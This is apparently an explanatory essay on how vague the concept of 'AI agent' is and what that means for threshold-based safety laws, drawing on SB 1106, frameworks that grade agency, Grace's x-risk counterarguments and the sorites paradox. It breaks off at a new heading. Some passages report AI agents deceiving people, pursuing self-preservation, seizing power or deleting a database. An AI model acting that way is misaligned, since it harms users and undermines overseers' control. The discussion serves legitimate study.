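# Graded agency and the vagueness of thresholds in safety rules

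## Rules that apply only to agents

An AI agent is, roughly, an AI system that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings instead of only answering questions. Lawmakers and AI companies have begun to write safety rules that apply only to agents, or only to systems that are autonomous enough. Such rules need a threshold, but agency has no obvious one, because systems can act with more or less human direction, on simple or complicated goals, for a few seconds or a few days. Where to draw the line is partly a question for law and computer science, but it also involves vagueness, which philosophers have long studied through words like "tall" and "heap".

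A company might install the same coding model in three ways. In suggestion mode, the model proposes the next few lines while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. In approval mode, the model takes a request such as "fix the login bug", reads the project and edits the files, but asks before each change. In unattended mode, it gets the same request in the morning, along with a network connection, and nobody checks on it until the next day. Which of these installations does a rule on "AI agents" cover?

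Unattended mode seems clearly to count as an agent, and suggestion mode seems clearly not to. Approval mode is harder to classify, partly because AI companies define agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two of their definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which probably excludes approval mode because the model cannot change a line until somebody agrees. Anthropic's definition depends on whether language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Approval mode probably meets that definition, since the model picks the files to open, decides what is wrong and drafts the repair, even though a human can veto it.

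### Agency, autonomy and capability

Computer scientists have long disagreed about what counts as an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions from the field, published between 1995 and 2024. The earliest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, so a thermostat qualifies. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that keep contributing to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. That excludes a thermostat, since its maker specified everything it does.

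Defining an agent as a system that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings leaves open how much of this is enough, which is what people dispute. Agency is the property, or more likely the bundle of properties, that makes something an agent. One of these is autonomy, the extent to which a system acts without human direction, approval or intervention. Another is goal-directedness, the extent to which pursuing an objective explains the system's behaviour. Suppose a coding model is repairing a login page, and when its repair breaks a test, it drops that repair and tries another. We can explain this rather well by saying that the model is trying to get the page working, but that explains much less about a model that completes a half-typed line.

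Capability is separate from autonomy. It is what a system can do when it tries, regardless of what its owners permit or what it is inclined to do. If a user changes one setting in approval mode so that the model no longer stops to ask, its autonomy increases a great deal. Its capability stays the same, because it has the same weights and tools, and the hardest bug it can fix hasn't changed. A robot vacuum cleaner has much more autonomy than capability, since it can roam a flat all afternoon with nobody home but can do almost nothing.

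The full step to unattended mode is messier, because the network connection changes both what the model can reach and how closely anyone supervises it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that one underlying model can have very different agentic profiles, depending on its environment and the tools developers attach to it. They contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. Both could run on the same weights. So the question "is this model an agent?" often has no answer until somebody specifies how the model is set up.

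Lawyers already have to consider how changes to an agent affect its legal treatment. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) discusses a personal assistant that Meta launched in Britain. An update that lets such an assistant take a new action, or that reduces human oversight, can change the legal analysis even if the product's overall purpose stays the same. A retailer might accept an agent that checks order status but want a separate assessment before it can request refunds.

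### What a threshold rule consists of

A threshold rule imposes duties when a system reaches a stated status, level or number, called the cutoff. Every such rule is based on a property the rule-maker cares about. The rule-maker needs a test for whether a system has that property, and must decide what duty starts when a system passes.

California's SB 1106, a 2026 bill by Senator Christopher Cabaldon, is a small example of all this. The property is being "agentic artificial intelligence", and the test for it is a paragraph in the bill. The duties are modest and fall on the state itself. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis of the bill, the Department of Technology would have to include agentic systems in its inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use, and the Office of Emergency Services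 would have to account for them in a risk analysis. The state Senate passed the bill 39 to 0. It then stalled in the Assembly, where a committee held it on August 13, according to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 1106* (2026).

Other proposals attach heavier duties to the same status. *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Warner's office, describes a draft bill under which AI agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty and would have to protect their data. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would go further. A company that knowingly runs an AI agent would be liable if the agent recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to put reasonable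 safeguards in place. The developer's duty thus depends on capability as well as agency, so a very capable hacking model that is not an "AI agent" would not trigger it.

The European Union's AI Act instead regulates "AI systems", which it describes as having varying levels of autonomy. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the Act deliberately leaves "agent" without a legal definition.

The main reason to give a rule a sharp threshold, even when the property behind it comes in degrees, is that companies must be able to tell whether the law covers them, according to the California committee's analysis. Their obligations and liability can depend on it, and neither they nor the courts should have to work through highly technical questions about system design to find out. With a sharp threshold, a company can check before it releases a product, an official can check afterwards, and ideally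 they get the same answer. If a duty instead grew smoothly with agency, both would have to measure agency, and they might get different results.

That advantage depends on having a test that people can run. The June version of SB 1106 covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning systems whose outputs involve an element of chance. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that otherwise supported the bill, objected that enforcement agencies would have to establish how stochastic a system is before any obligation could begin. The committee's amendments removed "stochastic" but introduced "independently", which raises much the same problem. Under the amended text, agentic AI is a system that can pursue multistep or abstract goals by "independently" breaking them into tasks, that changes course in light of results without waiting for the user's instruction or agreement, and that can affect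 things outside itself, for instance by running code. The definition excludes a system that only responds to direct prompts and also lacks access to the network or to a shell, the command line through which a program can run other programs.

This text excludes suggestion mode, provided it has no shell access, and covers unattended mode. Approval mode is not clearly covered or excluded. The model breaks the request into tasks by itself and changes its plan when a test fails, but it waits for consent before every edit. If it runs from a command line, it has shell access, so the exclusion does not apply. The text also uses the word "can", so if a user can turn off the approval step in the settings, perhaps every copy of the product qualifies, including those whose owners never change the setting.

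Other wordings of the same bill give other results. The June text covered only systems that could get out of their own network or shell, or their user's, which would probably exclude approval mode. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also objected to this wording, because a system that carried out tasks autonomously and used external services would not be covered if it lacked this one ability. The committee's analysis floated a version covering systems that act "autonomously or semi-autonomously", which would almost certainly include approval mode. All three wordings circulated within about three weeks, even though the bill had no registered opposition and nobody was disputing the duty itself.

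### Vagueness, ambiguity, generality and ignorance

Some of this trouble may come from hurried drafting, but some comes from the word "agent" itself. The remedy depends on what kind of defect the word has.

A word is vague when it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, and which no further facts would settle. Roy Sorensen's entry *Vagueness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who is 1.8 metres tall. Neither measuring him again nor thinking harder about the concept would settle whether he is tall. Approval mode seems to be a borderline case of "agent" in the same way. Many other installations could fall between it and unattended mode, asking before every second change, or every tenth, or only before deleting something. Nothing in the meaning of "independently" marks one of them as the first agent. Philosophers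 use series like this to construct the sorites paradox, an argument that no single step could be the one at which agency begins.

Ambiguity differs from vagueness. An ambiguous word has more than one meaning, and American law uses "agent" in two ways. In the law of agency, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, as an employee does for an employer. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of that law, for the position that a computer program is an instrument of the person using it, not an agent. In the technical sense, an AI agent acts toward another party's objectives much as a legal agent does, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, but it need not be a person. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, quoted in Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), calls certain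 programs "electronic agents" if they act "in whole or in part without review or action by an individual". A lawyer could therefore truthfully say that the coding model in unattended mode is an agent in one sense but not in another.

Stating which sense of "agent" one means removes the ambiguity, but it doesn't settle the case of approval mode, because the software sense is itself vague. Égré's 2026 entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, in which one expression corresponds to many others. The two still differ in practice. Someone who writes "agent" in a contract can usually say whether they meant a legal representative or a piece of software, but they are unlikely to have had a particular degree of independence in mind.

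A general word has one meaning that covers a wide range of things. "Open-weight model", in the sense of a model whose weights anyone can download, covers both a tiny spam filter and a language model with a trillion parameters. A lawmaker might find that far too broad and choose a narrower term, but it is normally clear whether a particular model's weights are available. A term's breadth therefore doesn't determine how vague it is, which matters when the California committee asks for definitions that are "simple and broad". The June text of SB 1106 was narrow but still vague, because the boundary of "stochastic" was unclear.

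Then there is plain ignorance. Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling assistant, and its managers do not know whether the assistant messages patients on its own or queues each message for a nurse. They cannot say whether they have bought an agent, but they could find out by reading the logs. Ordinary users are often in this position. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they did not know how extensively it might act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such cases relative borderline cases: the question has a definite answer, and only the means of reaching it are incomplete. In an absolute borderline case the question itself is incomplete. One way to tell them apart is to imagine handing over all the facts. With the logs, the settings and the source code, the hospital's managers would stop wondering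 whether the assistant sends its own messages. The programmer who uses approval mode may have all of these already and still not know whether to call it an agent. (A minority of philosophers, the epistemicists, think vague words do have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate, which would make vagueness a kind of ignorance after all. Reading more logs would not cure it.)

A lawmaker can stipulate a precise meaning for a vague word. A statute could provide that "agent" means any system that makes ten changes in a row without human approval. Legislatures often do this, and the result can be easy to apply. But Sorensen argues that such a stipulation changes the subject. Nobody can make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it, and a person who draws the line there is taking a liberty with the word to suit a special purpose. So lawmakers could not defend the ten-change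 statute by saying that agency begins at ten. A company whose system makes ten changes will want some other reason why it has a duty that a competitor whose system makes nine does not. If agency is graded, what could justify starting a duty at one point rather than another?

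## In what respects agency comes in degrees

Researchers who think agency comes in degrees usually grade it in several respects, and they disagree about which respects to count. A system can also be high in one respect and low in another, so people may disagree about which of two systems has more agency. Tallness is simpler because it depends only on height. Two people may argue about whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall, but once they have measured him and his brother, they will agree about which of them is taller.

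### What the main accounts grade

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, listed four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination, rather than defining agency as something a system either has or lacks. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if designed to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning covers decisions that depend on one another over time, and predictions about the distant future. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four properties.

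Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write up the results. A more agentic system would need only the topic. It would find the papers and compile the review, and the user would no longer decide which papers were relevant.

Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, a term they think lumps together things worth separating. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues write that such robots are autonomous but do not have agency. That is odd for an account that avoids yes-or-no answers, where "have very little agency" would fit better. Even people who set out to grade agency seem to want a point below which there is none.

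Leonard Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions of agency. The most basic is goal-directedness. A system is minimally goal-directed if it seeks out certain states in many situations and maintains them when something disturbs them, so that attributing goals to it helps us predict its behaviour. Bacteria are goal-directed in this sense, while pocket calculators are not. A highly goal-directed system also represents how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and picks the action with the best expected result. A system that has only learned which actions tend to pay off is less goal-directed.

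For Dung, autonomy begins with the ability to start acting without a prompt, and it increases as a system relies more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. A system has none if it only gives information to a human who then acts on it, and a little if it acts while a human supervises and corrects it. Planning depends on how far ahead a system can look, and on whether it has learned to value some outcomes merely as steps towards others. The last dimension, intentionality, is the ability to act for reasons. Dung suggests that a system has this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

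The same fact about a system can fall under different headings in different accounts. Suppose a user switches off the approval step in a coding model, so that it edits files without asking. This increases the model's autonomy in the ordinary sense. In Dung's scheme it mainly increases efficacy, since the model still waits for its first instruction, and in Chan and colleagues' scheme it increases directness of impact. A regulator who borrowed an "autonomy" scale from one of these accounts could easily measure something the legislature didn't intend.

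Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5. They point out that one model can have several agentic profiles. At autonomy level 0, a system can act only as its principal (the person or group it acts for) dictates. At level 3 it does most tasks by itself but needs input on critical decisions, and at level 5 nobody oversees it. Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through pursuing one goal fairly directly, to generating new goals without limit. Generality runs from having no useful ability, through mastering a single task such as one game, to handling every cognitive task humans can.

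Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. They distinguish simulated environments, environments that the system can affect only through humans, and physical ones. A system gets a 3 if it completely controls a simulation, has intermediate influence through people, or can make only small changes to the physical world. They describe these levels as heuristics that need refining. Still, a rule that began at efficacy level 3 would treat a program that completely controls a simulated game the same as a robot that can nudge real objects, even though they differ greatly in their potential to hurt people.

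*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. The paper looks for ways to build AI with less agency, such as narrowing its knowledge to one field, restricting the actions it can take, or keeping it from planning far ahead. Its main proposal, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence and remove the goals. Designers would train it to explain observations and estimate probabilities, but not to achieve anything in the world.

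All of these accounts include goals in some form and the ability to act on the world. But only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a separate scale for generality, only Dung includes acting for reasons, and only Bengio and colleagues include intelligence itself. Dung wants agency to be distinct from intelligence and counts bacteria as minimal agents. These differences matter for rules because generality and intelligence are largely matters of capability. If a lawmaker includes them, "more of an agent" will partly mean "more capable", and a highly intelligent chatbot that can only talk might score higher than a simple program that can move money.

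### Views that deny or qualify degrees

Many philosophers would say these accounts grade the wrong thing. In the classical view, an agent acts intentionally, for reasons that rest on mental states such as beliefs and desires. If a system has no such states, more tools or a longer planning horizon do not make it more of an agent. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about philosophy and AI, Facal (2026) describes a tension between this view and the usage of AI researchers, who often call something an agent without presupposing that it has subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) takes agents to be systems that things can be "up to", and concludes that the language models of the time were not yet agents.

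The usual candidates for an all-or-nothing condition on agency have graded parts. A truly all-or-nothing condition would give a safety rule a clear place to start, if anyone could apply it. Dung borrows an account of belief on which a system's informational states must be "sufficiently" separate from its motivations and must combine with one another "to varying degrees". A system could barely meet that condition, or almost meet it. The ability to reflect on one's reasons also seems to come in more and less impressive forms. So "has beliefs" may have borderline cases too, which would be harder to investigate than those of "acts without approval".

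The classical view also suits some purposes better than others. Whether a system acts for reasons plausibly matters to whether we can blame it. It matters much less to a company whose coding model deleted the customer database, because the loss is the same whether or not the model believed anything. A rule meant to prevent such losses has no obvious need to settle whether the model acted for reasons.

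A compromise is to require a minimum and allow degrees above it. Bent (2025), in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, calls the graded part "agenticness" to avoid the philosophical associations of "agency". For Bent, an agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning and adapt them to circumstances, and keep some representation of the environment's state between interactions. Only systems that meet all three conditions are graded, on environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (roughly, memory and consistency over time), learning and autonomy. Each of these has a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level.

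A standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies as an agent. Bent rates it at the threshold level for goals and for interacting with its surroundings, at the intermediate level for temporal coherence and autonomy, and lowest on learning, because it does not improve with experience. Simple chatbots do not qualify, since they typically have no meaningful effect on their environment and keep no lasting record of it. This approach sorts the easy cases sensibly and rules out calling a spam filter "slightly agentic".

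It doesn't remove the vagueness, though. An agent must "meaningfully and persistently" alter its environment, and some changes are only fairly meaningful or last only a while. Bent acknowledges that language models with tools are a significant edge case, and that their status depends on how developers have built the particular system. Yet these are the systems most people now mean by "AI agents". A coding model that has to ask before each edit still plans in several steps and keeps track of the project, but whether it alters anything depends on whether we credit the edit to the model or to the programmer who approved it.

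Dung also sets a minimum, minimal goal-directedness, but it is much lower. On this account, anything without it has no agency, because acting independently has no systematic purpose without goals. But Dung thinks we can best predict sufficiently complex language models by attributing to them the goal of predicting text accurately. If so, even a model that only completes half-typed lines meets the minimum. That may be fine for comparing AI systems with animals, which is one of Dung's aims, but a statute that used the same minimum would cover nearly every product built on a language model.

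Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) pose a more radical challenge in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from four conditions drawn from earlier work: an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself does not dictate. They call the collection of such choices a reference frame.

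In approval mode, we could draw the system's boundary around the coding model, around the model and the software that runs its commands, or around the model and the programmer who approves its edits. The system needs someone else's approval if it is the model alone, but not if it includes the programmer. Whether a system is the source of its actions similarly depends on which variables we put into our causal model of the situation. Goals are even harder to pin down. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat, stuck on 20 degrees, behaves exactly as if its goal were to set the room to 20 degrees, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The same problem arises mathematically when researchers try to infer a system's reward function (a formula scoring how good each outcome is) from its behaviour. A function that gives every outcome zero makes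 all actions equally good, so it always fits. To rule out such goals, we need some extra principle about which goals are meaningful.

Whether a system adapts also depends on what counts as adapting. A program might respond differently to different inputs but always give the same response to the same input. It adapts if any change in output counts, but under a stricter definition it is only following a fixed table.

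Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. The argument seems right as far as it goes, but it is less of a problem for regulation than it may appear. Speed also depends on the frame of reference, and speed limits work because everyone understands that they mean speed relative to the road. A rule could likewise define the system as the model and its software, excluding any human. But no boundary around an AI system is as obvious a choice as the road, so in choosing a frame the drafters would partly be choosing whom to regulate.

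Calling the choice "arbitrary", as Abel and colleagues do, probably goes too far. They mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we should treat something as an agent when doing so is useful, and some frames make a system's behaviour much easier to predict than others. Dung, who relies on Dennett for the minimal notion of goals, adds that the patterns in behaviour are objective even if we need a certain perspective to notice them. (Whether to look for goals in a system's behaviour or in its internal states is a further dispute, which *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses.)

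Other critics doubt that agency is a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone finds it useful. Gold is a natural kind, but weeds are not, because a plant is a weed only if somebody doesn't want it there. On this view "agent" is a handy summary of other facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them, and once we know those facts there is nothing left to discover about whether it is an agent. Derek Parfit held a similar view about personal identity. The summary works well for humans, who usually have all the relevant features together, but it may mislead us about AI systems, which often have some without the others.

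One can accept this and still grade agency. Dung defends the five dimensions as useful and deliberately takes no position on whether they capture what agency really is. Governments similarly regulate weeds by listing species. But if agency is only a summary, there is no hidden fact about where it begins, and lawmakers cannot expect researchers to find the boundary for them.

### Why several dimensions make a cutoff harder

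Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for four systems show how grading agency affects comparisons. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, ChatGPT-3.5 is an early chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 language model that can use tools such as a web browser, and Waymo makes self-driving cars.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
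| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Dung offers a cautious rule for comparing systems, under which one system has more agency than another if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some. By that rule, Claude with tools has more agency than AlphaGo. But the rule doesn't rank Claude against the Waymo car, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy while Claude has more generality. The rule ranks three of the six possible pairs of these four systems.

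To rank two systems that each score higher on a different dimension of agency, we have to decide how much each dimension counts. For example, an unsupervised warehouse robot might score 5 on autonomy and 1 on generality, while a versatile office assistant that checks in constantly might score 2 on autonomy and 5 on generality. If autonomy has a weight of 0.7 and generality 0.3, the robot gets 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 and the assistant gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9, so the robot is more of an agent. If we swap the weights, the robot gets 2.2 and the assistant gets 4.1, so the assistant is more of an agent. The two tie when autonomy has a weight of 4/7, or about 0.57.

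The meaning of "agent" does not determine whether autonomy should count for more or less than 57 per cent. Learning more about the two systems would not help, because we already know their scores. "More of an agent" is therefore itself vague, unlike "taller", which is precise even though "tall" is vague.

The weighted average also assumes that the levels are evenly spaced. A system that moves from autonomy level 1 to level 2 handles a range of automated tasks instead of one, with the principal ready to take over. A system that moves from level 4 to level 5 is no longer overseen at all. We have no reason to think these steps are the same size, and treating one of them as larger could change the ranking again.

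A cutoff makes matters worse. Suppose four drafters agree on the scores of A and B, and all choose 3 as the cutoff. The first covers any system with a weighted score of at least 3, using the weights that favour autonomy, and so covers A but not B. The second uses the reversed weights and covers B but not A. The third requires at least 3 on both dimensions and covers neither system. The fourth requires at least 3 on either dimension and covers both.

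Disagreements about a cutoff are simpler when agency is measured on a single scale. If one regulator sets the cutoff at 3 and a stricter one sets it at 2, the stricter rule covers everything the laxer one does, and they can argue about the systems in between. They could compromise on 2.5. With several dimensions, each of two rules may cover systems that the other leaves out, so neither is stricter overall. A company also has more ways to get under a cutoff. If a rule covers only systems that score at least 3 on both autonomy and generality, a company whose system scores 5 on autonomy and 3 on generality can avoid the rule by making the system slightly less general, while leaving it entirely unsupervised.

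Still, a rule-maker need not regulate agency in general. Someone worried about road accidents could consider autonomy and efficacy and ignore generality, and the comparison between Claude and the Waymo car would no longer be puzzling. Dung takes a similar approach to the risk that AI systems seek power and eventually disempower humanity. Goal-directedness seems necessary, because a system with no goals would not systematically accumulate power. Autonomy, efficacy and long-term planning seem to increase the danger. The relevance of intentionality is unclear, because a system that can reflect on its goals may be less predictable but may also be less inclined to seek power.

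Choosing dimensions by their connection to harm is surely better than weighing them by intuition. But we then need to know how much of each dimension is dangerous, and low scores do not guarantee safety. As Dung notes, people could deliberately use a system with little autonomy or efficacy to hurt others, and such a system might deceive the humans it deals with or find ways to gain more autonomy and efficacy.

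### How much goal-directedness is dangerous?

Katja Grace (2022) complains in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that arguments that AI could be catastrophic often leave open in what respects agency comes in degrees. The argument Grace criticises goes roughly as follows. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, because such systems are useful and training tends to produce them. If they are goal-directed, their goals will probably be bad for us. They would be able to take control of the future, so the future will probably be bad.

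Grace objects that "goal-directed" may not mean the same thing throughout the argument. Goal-directedness is plainly worrying in the strong sense, where a system is a utility maximiser that always does whatever best promotes a fixed ranking of outcomes, given what it believes. For many such rankings, it would have reason to control almost any resource, since almost any resource could help. But the systems that businesses want to buy may only tend to bring about some result in ordinary circumstances.

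Grace describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, followed by one with a better algorithm and then one that also operates the windows. A system much further along the spectrum seizes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, by upgrading the house, buying research or building a mining empire. We could say that all these systems have the goal of keeping the room at a certain temperature, but only the last one gives us a reason to fear for the planet. Showing that a system is goal-directed in roughly the way a thermostat is therefore does not show that it would behave like the last one.

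Many useful systems may fall in the skipped part. Grace imagines a machine built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to make houses tidy or tending to improve itself. Grace calls such machines weak pseudo-agents. Buyers might prefer them, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

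One reply is that weakly goal-directed systems will not stay that way. A system with conflicting urges wastes effort, so it has a reason to make its preferences more consistent, which makes it more like a utility maximiser. Grace grants that there may be some pressure of this kind but doubts that it reliably produces utility maximisers. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, and values oranges exactly as much as bananas. It notices that its treatment of oranges and pears is inconsistent and fixes this by valuing them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace admits that such failures may be rare. Defending the reply still requires estimating how strong the pressure is and how quickly it works, not just showing that it exists.

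Defenders of the original argument can also drop utility maximisation and define "goal-directed" as able to achieve objectives reliably. They can then argue that we want AI systems to do difficult things, and that a system that reliably does difficult things despite obstacles is dangerous if its objective is bad. This avoids switching between two meanings of "goal-directed", but it brings goal-directedness very close to capability and makes the danger a matter of degree, as Grace said. It also leaves open how reliable the system would have to be, and despite which obstacles.

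The multidimensional accounts suggest a better reply. On Dung's account, seeking power requires only minimal goal-directedness, and much of the danger can come from autonomy, efficacy and planning. A muddled system with access to a company's bank accounts and months without supervision might do more harm than a perfect maximiser that cares only about a chess game. Grace allows that the spectrum may have more than one dimension, and remarks that humans may not be very far along it yet already resemble utility maximisers enough to be alarming. If so, systems become dangerous at a degree of agency well below that of the mining empire.

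Grace described a world in which the objection would matter. In it, customers mostly want systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which transform inputs without trying to bring anything about, and companies can easily build them. Three years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that the leading companies were increasingly focused on general-purpose agents that plan and act across almost all human tasks. They also cited experiments suggesting that AI agents can deceive people or pursue goals that no operator specified, such as self-preservation. This makes Grace's reassuring scenario less likely, but it does not show that the systems are utility maximisers. If anything, it suggests that systems can behave worryingly without being utility maximisers.

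Bengio and colleagues would add that we should proceed with caution when a harm is extremely severe and its probability is unknown. That is a reason to start a safety duty earlier on the spectrum of agency than we otherwise would. It does not determine how much earlier, though nobody wants the duty to cover systems as simple as a thermostat.

Grace's objection therefore works against anyone who infers that a system is dangerous merely because it has goals, and lawmakers can make that inference too. A legislature might justify a rule by pointing to systems that would seize power, and then apply it to everything that pursues a goal by acting on its surroundings. The maker of a tidying robot that runs on reflexes could fairly object that the justification is about a different sort of machine. The legislature would then need some evidence that systems only as goal-directed as the robot already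 pose that danger.

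## The sorites argument against any cutoff for "agent"

Even with good evidence about which systems are dangerous, a legislature would have to choose a cutoff for its rule, and an old argument seems to rule out every choice. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap. So two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, nor do a million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The name "sorites" comes from *soros*, the Greek word for heap.

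### Twenty-one configurations

The argument works just as well on the coding model. Suppose its developer offers it in 21 configurations, each of which adds one permission to the previous one.

1. It completes the line that the programmer is typing.
2. It may suggest several lines at once.
3. It may read the rest of the open file.
4. It may read the other files in the project.
5. It may take a request in words, such as "fix the login bug", and suggest a change.
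6. It may suggest changes to several files at once.
7. It may write a change into a file once the programmer approves.
8. It may run the project's tests once the programmer approves.
9. It may run the tests without asking.
10. It may rework a change that fails a test before showing it to the programmer.
11. It may correct comments in the code without asking.
12. It may change one line of code without asking.
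13. It may change up to ten lines without asking.
14. It may change any number of lines without asking.
15. It may create files without asking.
16. It may delete files without asking.
17. It may read web pages.
18. It may download and install other software.
19. It may send data to other computers.
20. It may carry on for an hour with nobody watching.
21. It may carry on overnight with nobody watching.

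Suggestion mode is near the top of this list, approval mode is somewhere between 7 and 10, and unattended mode is configuration 21. Some steps are larger than others, but anyone who finds a step too large can split it. Between 12 and 13, for instance, one could add limits of two lines, three lines and so on.

A sorites series needs an agreed order, and these configurations seem to have one even though agency has several dimensions. Each configuration keeps every permission the earlier ones had, so it seems at least as high as its predecessor on every dimension. Even Dung's cautious rule for comparing systems would therefore put them in this order.

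Write N(k) for "configuration k is not an agent". The argument is then:

- Starting premise: N(1).
- Small-step premise: for every k from 1 to 20, if N(k), then N(k + 1).
- Conclusion: N(21).

The small-step premise implies that if configuration 1 is not an agent, neither is configuration 2. Configuration 1 is not an agent, so configuration 2 isn't either. Using the premise again gives the same conclusion for configuration 3, and after 20 uses, for configuration 21. But configuration 21 is a model that works all night on the open internet with nobody watching, so it is absurd to conclude that it is not an agent. The argument's only rule of logic is modus ponens, which takes us from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q".

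The argument also works in reverse. Configuration 21 is clearly an agent. By the small-step premise, if 20 were not an agent, 21 would not be one either, so 20 must be an agent. Repeating this reasoning down to configuration 1 leads to the conclusion that a program that finishes half-typed lines is an agent. Because both directions use the same premise, a company that relied on it to escape a rule on agents would also be supporting the case for extending the rule to autocomplete.

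Another version of the argument seems to prove that a sharp line exists. Configuration 1 is not an agent and configuration 21 is, so somewhere in the list a configuration that is not an agent must be followed immediately by one that is. Yet it is hard to believe that permission to correct comments, say, could turn a system that is not an agent into one that is.

Most philosophers reject the small-step premise, which says that a small enough change never affects whether the word "agent" applies. Crispin Wright calls words with this property "tolerant". A few philosophers, including Peter Unger, accept the argument's conclusion for words like "heap" and hold that there are no heaps. Someone could similarly say that there are no agents, but the same reasoning would rule out rich people and bald people, and it would leave lawmakers with very few usable words. The main replies instead explain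 how the small-step premise can be false even though every step looks harmless.

### A line that nobody can find

Epistemicists such as the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson accept that there is a sharp line. Williamson (2016) holds that at some stage removing one grain leaves you without a heap, but you cannot recognise that stage when it arrives. Applied to the coding model, this view implies that exactly one of the 20 steps turns a non-agent into an agent, perhaps the step from configuration 12 to configuration 13.

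Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, argued that epistemicists must give a reason to believe in these hidden boundaries and explain why we cannot find them. Williamson's reason is largely that the alternatives require revising standard logic, which is simple, powerful and well tested. On this view, people's use of a word determines its boundary, although nobody can work out how.

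Williamson uses a margin for error to explain why we cannot find the boundary. Suppose configuration 12 is the last non-agent. Someone who judges that it is not an agent is right only by luck, because configuration 13 is so similar that the same person could easily have said the same of it. Our grasp of the word "agent" isn't fine enough to separate them. We can therefore know that a configuration is not an agent only if the next one isn't an agent either, so we cannot know that configuration 12 is not an agent.

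The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes the situation more mysterious. If usage determines the boundary according to some formula, we could check a proposed formula only by seeing whether it gave the right boundary, and we cannot know where that boundary is. So the formula seems unknowable too.

But if Williamson is right, a statute that used the word "agent" without defining it would contain an exact cutoff, and a company could break the law with no possible way of finding out. Williamson mentions a person whom the council charges with dumping a heap of sand in a public place, and who might have to pay a large fine depending on what "heap" means. Asking researchers to locate the line would be pointless, since the theory implies that they would fail. It is also unclear why lawmakers should want that line. Its position would depend on how people use the word "agent",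 presumably including its use in marketing, and we have no reason to expect systems to become dangerous at the same point.

### A gap that somebody can fill

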